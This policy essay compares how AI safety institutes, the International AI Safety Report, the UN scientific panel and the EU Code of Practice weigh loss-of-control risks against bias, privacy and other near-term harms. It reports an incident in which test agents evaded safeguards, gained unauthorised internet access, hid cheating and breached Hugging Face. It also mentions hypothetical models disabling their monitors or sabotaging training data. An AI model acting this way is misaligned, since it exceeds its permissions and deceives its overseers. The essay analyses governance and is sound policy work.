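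Politics explains the February 2025 announcement better than a general staff shortage, which would be unlikely to produce such a selective change. Kyle dropped bias but kept fraud, manipulation and loss of control. The timing also suggests a political motive. Meyer notes that the UK had just joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration from the Paris AI summit, where US Vice President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Meyer thinks the British government was aligning itself with Trump's. He may be right, but nobody has produced an instruction or request from Washington, and Kyle said the change reflected what the public expected of the institute.

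The security explanation fits Kyle's additions, which were a team on crime and stronger ties between AISI and defence and intelligence bodies. It does not explain why he kept loss of control as a separate domain, which soon had a multimillion-pound fund. In Britain, the focus on security seems to have protected work on loss of control, but not work on bias, because ministers could present a model that deceives its operators as a security threat.

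In the US, politics and security favored the same change in priorities. Trump had already revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered civil liberties, and Lutnick complained of censorship when he renamed the institute. His list of national security risks also left out loss of control. The weakest explanation here is that loss of control crowded out near-term harms, because Lutnick gave it no visible priority.

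Loss of control is most likely to have crowded out other work at AISI in the months after the July 2026 incident, when staff had to investigate the agents, rebuild test environments and review old results. None of the eight posts that followed the incident report, up to 26 October, is mainly about societal harms. But the two societal teams produced only 8 of the 66 posts between the renaming and the incident report. At that rate, there is about a 36% chance that eight posts would include none from those teams. The repairs could also have delayed every kind of test, including those for biological weapons. A large study of chatbot users could also be under way without having produced a post.

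## International expert panels: what their reports cover and leave out

AI institutes rarely publish how they divide their staff between subjects, but readers can count the pages an expert report gives to each one. Two international panels now review the evidence on AI for governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one, which writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and co-chairs the other, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 the safety report stopped covering several near-term harms, partly because the UN panel was due to cover broader concerns.

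### What the 2026 edition dropped

The safety report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio (2025) presented the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, as the work of 96 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. That edition had sections on thirteen kinds of risk, compared with eight in the 2026 edition. The report no longer has sections on bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage. It also no longer has sections on the concentration of the AI market in a few firms or the gap between countries in AI research, and the footnote about the change doesn't mention these two.

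In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" after "extensive consultation", but he doesn't say whom he consulted or whether anyone objected. He also argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high.

Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they include harms already documented, such as scams and non-consensual intimate images. By that definition, bias in the newest models could also count. They base the distinction between frontier risks and broader impacts on the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, which listed misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier risks and fairness, privacy and human rights as broader impacts. The governments at Bletchley recognised both groups, so their declaration allowed a report limited to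 frontier risks but didn't require one.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which had stopped working on bias a year earlier, provides part of the report's secretariat. But it also provided part of the secretariat for the 2025 edition, and the writers had full discretion over the content of both editions.

### The page count

The contents pages list where each section starts, so the gap between one starting page and the next gives a section's approximate length.

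| Section on risks | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliability | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | – |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | – | 7 |
| Research gap between countries | 4 | – |
| Market concentration | 5 | – |
| Environment | 11 | – |
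| Privacy | 5 | – |
| Copyright | 5 | – |
| Total | 87 | 51 |

Bias, environment, privacy and copyright took up 29 pages in 2025, a third of the total. When these topics lost pages, the section on loss of control also shrank, from ten pages to eight. Its share of the total still rose from 11.5% to 15.7%, because the rest of the report shrank faster.

Malicious use, the first four rows of the table, takes up 26 pages in both editions, but its share rose from 30% of the 2025 total to 51% of the 2026 total. Everything other than malicious use and loss of control fell from 51 pages to 17. However, fake content and crime, which the table counts as malicious use, are also near-term harms. Counting their five pages in each edition as near-term harms instead brings that category to 56 pages in 2025 (64%) and 22 in 2026 (43%).

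The 2025 edition is the better test of whether loss of control crowds out near-term harms, because it had to cover both in one report. It gives the environment more pages than loss of control, and bias nearly as many, so the section lengths show no sign of crowding out. The 2026 change was a narrowing of scope that the team announced and explained.

These figures are rough because sections can start anywhere on a page, so each length could be wrong by almost a page in either direction. With that margin, loss of control had between 10% and 13% of the pages in 2025 and between 13% and 18% in 2026, so its share probably rose, but perhaps only very slightly. The fall from ten pages to eight is less certain, since a page may hold more words in one edition than in the other. The count leaves out eight pages on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify), which were among the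 risks in 2025 but moved to the chapter on risk management in 2026. Including them would lower the 2025 share for loss of control to 10.5%.

Section headings also may not show everything a report covers. In the 2025 report, the risk-management chapter has six more pages on privacy, covering technical methods of protecting it. In a foreword to the 2026 report, India's technology minister listed concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, though no section on risks has that title. Length is also a poor guide to how much effort went into a topic.

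The narrowing also coincided with changes in the writing group. Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy use of language models, and Deborah Raji, known for auditing biased facial recognition software, were in the 2025 group but not the 2026 one. People leave such groups for many reasons, and Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, who have both worked on algorithmic discrimination, remained as senior advisers. Still, if specialists leave when their subjects are dropped, a later team will find it harder to bring those subjects back.

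### The UN panel and its July report

The UN General Assembly created its panel on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution calls for annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, and allows shorter "thematic briefs" on particular issues. The panel supplies evidence to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss AI policy, but doesn't recommend policies itself.

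The Assembly appointed 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity for three-year terms. Most are scientists, but they also include a philosopher and a journalist. At least five, including Bengio, had contributed to the safety report.

Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They emphasised different risks when they presented the panel's preliminary report at a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026. Ressa spoke at length about disinformation and its effects on democracy, drawing on her experience in the Philippines. Bengio stressed that nobody has a technical guarantee that AI systems will follow instructions or laws, and that evidence of deceptive behaviour is growing. But Ressa also listed uncertain control among her three main points, and Bengio also discussed disinformation and the concentration of power.

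Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that forty people had to agree on it, so the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The need for agreement may shorten the discussion of loss of control more than that of deepfakes, because experts disagree more about where loss of control could lead. The members also had only about a month and a half to write the report.

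They organised their detailed findings into seven domains.

| Domain | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 |
| Economic implications | 1 |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 |
| Management, governance and reliability | 3 |

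The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not give loss of control its own domain. The security domain lists it as an alignment risk alongside bias, deception and sycophancy, and a box on the cyber capabilities of new models takes up much of that domain. Loss of control gets more attention earlier in the report, among eight general findings. One finding is that AI agents are a "step change" for governance, and loss of control is the first point under it.

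Several launch headlines were about the speed of AI, such as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026), or the balance of risks and benefits, such as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) was neutral. The exception was The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, apparently a garbled version of Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

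None of the four headlines mentions discrimination, privacy or children, although the two domains on rights, culture and child safety fill five of the report's eighteen pages. None mentions loss of control either, though four headlines are too few to represent the press as a whole. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI itself encouraged the focus on speed. The web page for its *Preliminary Report* describes the central warning as the failure of safeguards to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

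In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. He points out that this definition fits badly with the panel's own finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. His criticism applies to both near-term harms and loss-of-control risks, since a company chose how to train and release both the chatbot that flatters a suicidal user and the agent that breaks its instructions.

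### The Hugging Face incident

Three weeks after the launch, *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that during an internal test its models had autonomously broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) places the events between May and July. Agents got around the test's safeguards, gained unauthorised internet access and hid their attempts to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined.

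The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, was about the incident. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

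The panel's immediate lesson from the breach is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver lesson is that agents trained by today's methods may come to pursue their own goals, deliberately disobey safety rules and hide what they have done. Better security would have made the breach less likely, but it wouldn't remove an agent's reasons for attempting one. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will remain controllable.

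The brief counts any failure to reliably steer or stop an autonomous system as loss of control. Bengio helps lead both panels, but the 2026 safety report defines the term more narrowly, counting only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Anyone comparing how much the two panels write about loss of control is therefore comparing slightly different subjects.

### Whether the incident changed the panel's priorities

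In July the panel had named some of the briefs it planned to write, including ones on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It also listed space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets as possible topics. Loss of control was not on the list. Ressa said at the launch that members had had "a big discussion" about a brief on children. Yet the panel's first brief was about the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier.

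This looks like one of the bursts of attention that Jones and Baumgartner describe, but the panel had said it would issue briefs on pressing issues as they arose, and its July report had already singled out agents. It would have been failing at its job if it had ignored the clearest real-world example so far. The panel gave no publication dates for the briefs on its list, so nobody can show that the incident delayed them.

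The panel's second brief, released in November just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, returned to a very different subject, AI capacity-building. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, it examines what countries need to benefit from AI, including expertise, relevant data and the ability to evaluate systems. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that countries can adapt openly available models or build narrower systems for particular tasks, and so avoid many of the risks.

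Capacity-building wasn't on the July list either. An incident prompted the first brief and a summit may well have influenced the timing of the second, while the environment and child safety still had no briefs in late November. This way of choosing topics may disadvantage subjects with steady, well-documented harms and no single dramatic event. That would be true even if loss of control were outside the panel's mandate, because a cyberattack or an election scandal could take priority just as easily.

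The capacity brief contains material on both safety and fairness. The panel found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. A test set written with native speakers could show both that a model gives worse medical advice in a language and that it helps criminals more readily in that language. A panel of computer scientists from a few rich countries could easily have missed this complementarity between safety and fairness work.

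Two briefs are too few to establish a pattern. The next annual report, which the panel is preparing for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, will be better evidence. If coverage of loss of control grows from a few paragraphs to a chapter while coverage of the environment stays at one paragraph, the incident will have had a lasting effect on the panel's priorities. If both grow, the September brief will look more like a quick response to an emergency.

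### Who took up the subjects that the safety report dropped

The UN panel covers all six subjects that lost their sections in the safety report, but in very different depth.

| Subject | Pages in the 2025 safety report | Coverage in the UN panel's July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11 | One paragraph, an entry on missing evidence and a planned brief |
| Bias | 8 | Two short points on discrimination, and much more on languages |
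| Market concentration | 5 | One of the eight general findings |
| Privacy | 5 | Short points on surveillance, data collection and companion chatbots |
| Copyright | 5 | Two passing mentions |
| Research gap between countries | 4 | Much of two general findings, and later the capacity brief |

The panel covered inequality between countries and the power of a few companies most fully. It reports that a single supplier has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the production of advanced AI, and that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. It also notes that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. A panel from 37 countries probably has the most to add on these subjects.

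The July report covers discrimination less well. Its two points that deal directly with biased systems total fewer than 70 words, and they mostly state that the problem exists and affects disadvantaged groups more. The panel is much more specific about unequal performance between languages. For example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Many Western studies neglect this form of bias, but a regulator can't learn from it whether a chatbot ranks job applicants differently by race or sex.

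The longest section on any risk in the 2025 safety report was about the environment. The UN panel gives the subject one paragraph, which lists energy use, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, then acknowledges that standard ways of measuring these effects are lacking. The panel mentions copyright twice, once as a legal question that can discourage investment and once in a list of laws that may need to adapt. It hasn't announced a brief on copyright.

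This should not be blamed on loss of control, because the panel had seven domains to cover in six weeks and treated almost everything briefly. The point headed loss of control in the July report is only about 80 words long, barely more than the panel wrote on discrimination, though the report returns to deception and human oversight elsewhere. The panel also covered near-term subjects that had no section of their own in either edition of the safety report. For example, it cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

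The safety report covers only general-purpose AI. The UN panel also focuses on general-purpose systems, and it discusses software built for a single task mostly for its benefits, such as screening for eye disease or forecasting droughts. Readers who rely on these two panels will therefore learn little about discrimination by single-task software, for instance in hiring and welfare fraud detection, even though much of the best-known algorithmic discrimination came from such software.

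### Whether the narrower report is better

Bengio's case for narrowing the safety report is strongest for subjects that few other people can assess. Energy economists and copyright lawyers can assess their own subjects without help from machine-learning researchers, but very few people can judge whether a test for deception in AI systems is valid. The report had about as many contributors in 2026 as in 2025, and they had five fewer subjects to cover and review. The 2026 edition also added more specific scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

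The UN panel has benefited from that work. For example, it cites the 2026 edition on the lack of independent safety testing and on the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. A specialised report can save a broad panel from reviewing the same experiments again, so separate reports on the two categories can still complement each other to some extent.

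It is harder to tell whether the remaining sections are more rigorous. They aren't longer on the whole, since those on loss of control, biological attacks and the labour market all have fewer pages. Reviewers could test for rigour by checking the claims in the 2025 and 2026 sections on the same subject against their sources. If the error rate fell by more than it did in comparable reports that kept their scope, narrowing the scope would be a plausible explanation.

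The first argument against narrowing the safety report's scope is that Bengio's team left subjects to a UN panel whose plans and working methods nobody yet knew. The team finished planning the report in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the panel. UN members had agreed on the idea of a panel in 2024, so its creation was expected, but it did not meet until 3 March, after the report's 2026 edition came out in February.

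The 2025 edition's sections on bias and privacy are still available, but writing ended on 5 December 2024, so they describe models that are now two years old. Neither panel has replaced them with anything of similar depth.

Separating the subjects also makes conflicts between them easier to overlook. Companies can watch for dangerous behaviour by recording and analysing how people use their models. This helps against both malicious use and loss of control, but the records may contain medical questions or private confessions. The UN panel notes that no common standard exists for analysing such data while protecting privacy. A panel whose report covers monitoring in detail but has no section on privacy is poorly equipped to work out what that standard should be.

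Leaving topics out can also weaken a panel's political influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientific panels lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Governments that worry more about jobs, languages or dependence on foreign companies than about AI agents escaping human control may pay less attention to a report that omits much of what concerns them. But a panel that tries to satisfy everyone covers some topics too briefly, as the UN panel did with its 70 words on biased systems.

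Dropping copyright and the environment from the safety report is easy to defend, because assessing them takes different experts and data. The case for dropping bias and privacy is weaker, because they concern the same models that the report already examines, and often the same tests and safeguards. Bengio's team could have kept perhaps five pages on these two subjects, in a report of more than 150, until the UN panel had published a fuller assessment.

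## Codes of practice and standards: how the list of risks gets written

Codes of practice and technical standards set out what companies should do about a risk, whereas expert panels can only inform governments about it. If the drafters of a code leave a risk off their list, companies may not test for it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is unusually well documented because its drafters published three drafts before the final version and explained many of their changes. The first two drafts required companies to assess large-scale discrimination, but the third dropped this requirement.

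The AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice fills in the details. It is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act in another way. According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the drafting. Independent chairs selected by the EU AI Office wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and a separate group dealt with risk assessment.

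### From six required risks to four

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies could add others, such as large-scale privacy violations. The drafters hadn't settled the list, and they asked participants what makes a risk systemic and how the Code should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

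In December the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks that companies had to treat as systemic. Large-scale illegal discrimination was still one of them, although Torchio and Goodger write that critics faulted the draft for making it optional. The draft now tied this risk to a model's own tendencies and excluded deliberate misuse. Companies had to consider other risks, such as privacy violations and non-consensual intimate images, but did not have to treat them as systemic. They had to define a level they would consider unacceptable for every systemic risk they identified.

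The main change came in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four "selected" risks and puts discrimination in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, the environment and financial stability.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
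| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Not a separate risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required if illegal | Required if illegal | For potential consideration | Considered under fundamental rights |
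| Privacy | Company may add it | Must consider | For potential consideration | Considered under fundamental rights |

A company had to select any risk in the appendix that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, so critics who called these risks optional slightly overstated the case. But the company made both judgements itself, and the duties that followed were lighter. It had to define unacceptable levels only for the four selected risks.

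The drafters said the risks they had removed from the main list were serious but "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act and by the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. They said they had dropped the duty to define unacceptable levels for other risks because participants had told them that such levels might not suit every risk.

That second reason isn't very convincing for discrimination. A company can measure how often a model recommends equally qualified applicants from different groups. US employment regulators have long treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Loss of control is harder to quantify. The third draft's example of an unacceptable level is a scenario with no figure, in which a model sabotages future models by corrupting their training data.

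Some near-term harms stayed on the main list under harmful manipulation, which the third draft defines to include large-scale fraud and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as age or ethnicity. The required risks would therefore cover a model that is good at talking older people out of their savings, but not one that ranks their job applications lower.

### The objections

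Civil society groups protested within days. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argues that the drafters read the AI Act too narrowly. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and its recitals mention discrimination. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents that breach laws protecting fundamental rights. If technical standards neglect those rights, the Act lets the European Commission write its own rules. CDT therefore found it odd that a code could neglect them.

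CDT also pointed out that the draft required outside experts to assess the most capable models, but only for the risks that the company had identified. If a company left out discrimination, the assessors didn't have to ask why. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that a company could refuse to tell European businesses that build on its model about risks it hadn't selected. Those businesses might then use the model in hiring or lending without knowing about its biases.

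The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, also objected to the downgrading of fundamental rights. Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act took a similar view. They argued in a public letter, recounted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, that such risks can come simply from many people using a model, whether or not it is unusually capable.

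Tech Policy Press blames pressure from companies. Torchio and Goodger offer some support for this, citing a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to the Commission and describing attempts by US officials to influence the Code. Experts in the working groups also said that the process became less transparent around the time of the third draft. But companies had reasons to resist every duty in the safety chapter, including those on loss of control, so lobbying may explain why the list got shorter but not why discrimination was the risk removed.

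Nothing suggests that the drafters removed discrimination to make room for loss of control. The list had no fixed length, and loss of control had been on it from the start. The two may have competed in a weaker way, because each required risk means more tests for companies to pay for. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes tension during the negotiations between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. The wider list would have made companies' costs harder to predict.

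### The final version

The chairs finished the Code in July 2025. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They had dropped the appendix of risks for potential consideration but had not put discrimination back on the main list.

As Hacker and colleagues explain, a risk can count as systemic under the final Code in two ways. Companies must always treat four "specified" risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Discrimination falls under fundamental rights, and the Code also lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk.

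Torchio and Goodger welcome the Code's final text because, in their view, it no longer ranks systemic risks. The text drops the labels that sorted risks into tiers, but a ranking remains in practice, because a company can decide that discrimination isn't systemic but can't decide this about loss of control. Torchio and Goodger themselves recommend adding discrimination to the Code's appendix in a future revision. They are right, though, that the wider search for risks matters, because companies must examine whether harms to mental health or the spread of child sexual abuse material are systemic and document how they reached their answer.

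Brando Benifei helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, he says that he and his colleagues secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that companies also won important concessions.

### How the legal definition selects risks

The law did constrain the chairs. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model.

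Everything depends on what "specific" means. Hacker and colleagues set out three readings:

- The whole category of risk must be absent from less advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if a new model helped an attacker much more than an old one did.
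- The risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Writing text would be enough, so discrimination and false statements could easily qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk fits the Act best. Loss of control clearly counts as a systemic risk on this reading, because a weak model can't copy itself to other computers or deceive the people testing it. Discrimination may not count, because old models discriminate too, and this reading excludes any harm that is equally bad in old and new models, however severe it is.

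The evidence on whether bias grows with capability is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which training reduced some explicit biases in larger models, and other research in which implicit bias increased with size. CDT cites a study of African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Findings like this are probably the best way to bring discrimination under the current definition, because they tie the harm to the model's size. But a regulator would need similar evidence for each kind of bias.

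A harm could also count as systemic because of how many people it affects. Suppose an older model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified minority applicants and screens 100,000 of them a year, which makes 10,000 wrongful rejections. A newer model halves the rate to 5%, but because it is better, many more employers adopt it and it screens a million a year. It wrongly rejects 50,000 people, five times as many as the older model, even though the risk to each applicant is lower. Hacker and colleagues count wide use as part of the risk and conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as systemic. A company that prefers the rate per applicant could conclude the opposite.

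A model may also stop meeting the test when a better one comes out, because it is no longer among the most advanced, even though just as many people use it and it harms them in the same way. Hacker and colleagues would drop the link to the most advanced models from the definition of systemic risk. Lawmakers could still limit the heaviest duties to large models or large companies, as a practical choice about whom to regulate.

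The definition would make discrimination difficult to include even if the Act didn't cover loss of control, which is a reason to doubt that sharing a code pushed discrimination down the list. The Act itself favours risks that grow with capability, and all four specified risks are of this kind.

### Two risks under the final Code

Suppose a company is about to release a model and has two worries. The model might switch off the software that monitors it when working as a programming agent. When employers use it to screen job applicants, it might also give lower scores to people who write in a minority dialect.

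A model switching off the monitoring is a loss-of-control risk, so the company must treat it as systemic. It has to work out how this could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the result would be, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code calls for at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless the company can conclusively rule out the risk with simpler ones.

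The dialect problem starts a step earlier, when the company lists it as a possible risk to fundamental rights and asks whether it meets the legal definition. The company considers whether the risk is specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, whether it would have a significant impact on the EU market, and whether it could spread through products that other companies build. If all three answers are yes, the company has to assess and reduce this risk as well. If any answer is no, it records its reasoning and the Code requires nothing more on this risk.

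The company therefore has to justify skipping the dialect assessment, but it can do so before it has tested the model's scores. As a result, it may never collect the evidence that would show a large effect. Similarly, the US Forest Service was slow to study the spotted owl, which left outsiders with little to criticise.

The AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, but perhaps too late. Torchio and Goodger point out that companies don't have to submit the full report on a model until they release it. By then employers may already be connecting it to their hiring software. The delay may be more dangerous for loss of control, because a model can get out of control while the company is still using it internally.

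The difference between the two risks is smaller for a conscientious company. The Code doesn't prevent it from testing for dialect bias, and a company that already runs thousands of automated tests could add this one with little extra work. The Code matters most for companies that do only what is required of them.

### What other EU laws cover

The drafters' main argument for removing discrimination from the list was that other laws deal with it better. One is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks in four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and harms such as gender-based violence and damage to public health or minors.

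Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better than the AI Act does. It names non-discrimination explicitly. Under that act, a risk doesn't have to be specific to the most advanced technology or affect the EU market, so a platform can't use either argument to avoid addressing discrimination. The act's four groups of systemic risk don't include loss of control. The AI Act is close to the opposite, since it makes loss of control a required risk.

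This division of labour would make sense if both laws applied to the same products, but often they don't. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications isn't a platform, so the Digital Services Act doesn't cover its decisions. CDT notes that these duties apply to a model's developer only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine and uses the model there. Even where the duties apply, platforms' risk reports focused more on what users do than on the platforms' own algorithms, according to an early analysis.

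Some products fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under the AI Act's recitals, officials should presume that a company has met its duties on systemic risk for these products if it complies with the DSA, unless significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this works only if companies study the model and the platform together. Their example is Grok's sexualised images on X. A company that assessed only the model would miss how quickly X spreads the images, and one that assessed only the platform might miss how easily Grok makes them.

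The drafters also relied on the AI Act's own rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education and credit. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for bias and manage risks to fundamental rights. CDT replies that these duties fall on whoever builds the hiring software, and that this company often can't change the model underneath. It may not even learn about the model's biases, because the third draft didn't require the model's developer to pass on what it had found. (A separate duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applies mainly to public authorities and a limited set of private companies.)

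The larger problem is that the high-risk rules aren't in force. When the drafters made their argument in March 2025, most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since delayed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The rules for general-purpose models kept to their timetable. They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

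For at least sixteen months, the Commission can act against a company that ignores loss of control in a new model, while the Act's main protections against biased hiring software don't yet bind anyone. Existing equality and data protection laws still give victims some remedies, but mostly after the harm, and an applicant who never learns why software rejected them is unlikely to sue. The drafters couldn't have known about the delay. They took the same risk as the *International AI Safety Report*, which left subjects to a UN panel that hadn't yet begun its work.

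Agents may widen the gap further. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent isn't necessarily a high-risk system, because that classification depends largely on its developer's intended use. A general assistant that a small business uses to sort job applications could fall outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Code requires extensive work to prevent misuse, but that the Act does too little to make agents' decisions fair.

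The Code's list of risks may also influence the formal technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the AI Act. Torchio and Goodger expect the standards to take up to three years, and the Code is meant to serve until then. The 5Rights Foundation letter warned that the Code's third draft would be a poor model for the standards because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information. The final version is better in this respect, but a standards committee that starts from its four specified risks would still have to add discrimination to the list.

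### Standards without a required list

Some standards prescribe a process and let each organisation decide which risks to address, which avoids a dispute over the list. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which is voluntary. It has four functions: "govern" (assign responsibility), "map" (identify risks), "measure" (assess them) and "manage" (decide what to do). An organisation can use the same steps for discrimination and loss of control.

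An organisation that lists both bias and loss of control as risks has to decide which to address first. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to start by measuring the most significant risks, but leaves them to judge which those are. Many organisations do this by scoring each risk for likelihood and severity and multiplying the two. Suppose a company scores biased hiring advice at 5 out of 5 for likelihood and 3 for severity, and loss of control at 1 and 5. Bias scores 15 and loss of control scores 5, so bias comes first. If the company adds a rule to deal with any risk of maximum severity before the others, the order reverses. Both approaches are compatible with the framework, so an outsider who knows only that the company follows it can't tell which approach the company uses.

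*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on NIST's framework and shows how users can add their own priorities. This guide for developers of large models, written at the University of California, Berkeley, identifies the minimum steps a developer should take. These include setting limits for unacceptable risk and checking for factors that could make harm significant, severe or catastrophic. The checklist of factors includes both "correlated bias and discrimination" and loss of control.

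Barrett and colleagues put bias on this list because many organisations may use the same model. An applicant can avoid one employer's biased software by applying elsewhere, but may face the same bias again if most employers use the same model. This resembles the argument about reach that civil society groups made in the EU, and here it gives discrimination the same standing as loss of control.

Under the profile, developers should also track important risks they can't yet measure. This addresses the main danger in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, that effort moves to whatever is easiest to measure. It's a fairly weak remedy, since a developer can record a risk every year and never act on it. But the record would at least let a manager or auditor ask why nothing had changed.

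When the Berkeley team revised the profile in January 2025, it expanded the coverage of both near-term harms and loss-of-control risks, with more material on manipulation, on models that deliberately do badly in tests, and on disruption to jobs. Expanding both is easier in a voluntary guide than in an institute, because another paragraph takes little effort to write and nobody has to carry out the extra work.

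NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI is more specific than its main framework. It covers twelve risks, including harmful bias, privacy, environmental effects and information about weapons of mass destruction. Loss of control isn't among them, because NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence already existed and set aside speculative risks from future systems. The EU's list includes loss of control and dropped discrimination because it was limited to risks specific to the most advanced models. NIST's evidence rule had nearly the opposite effect. It would probably give a different result today, because agents have since broken out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face.

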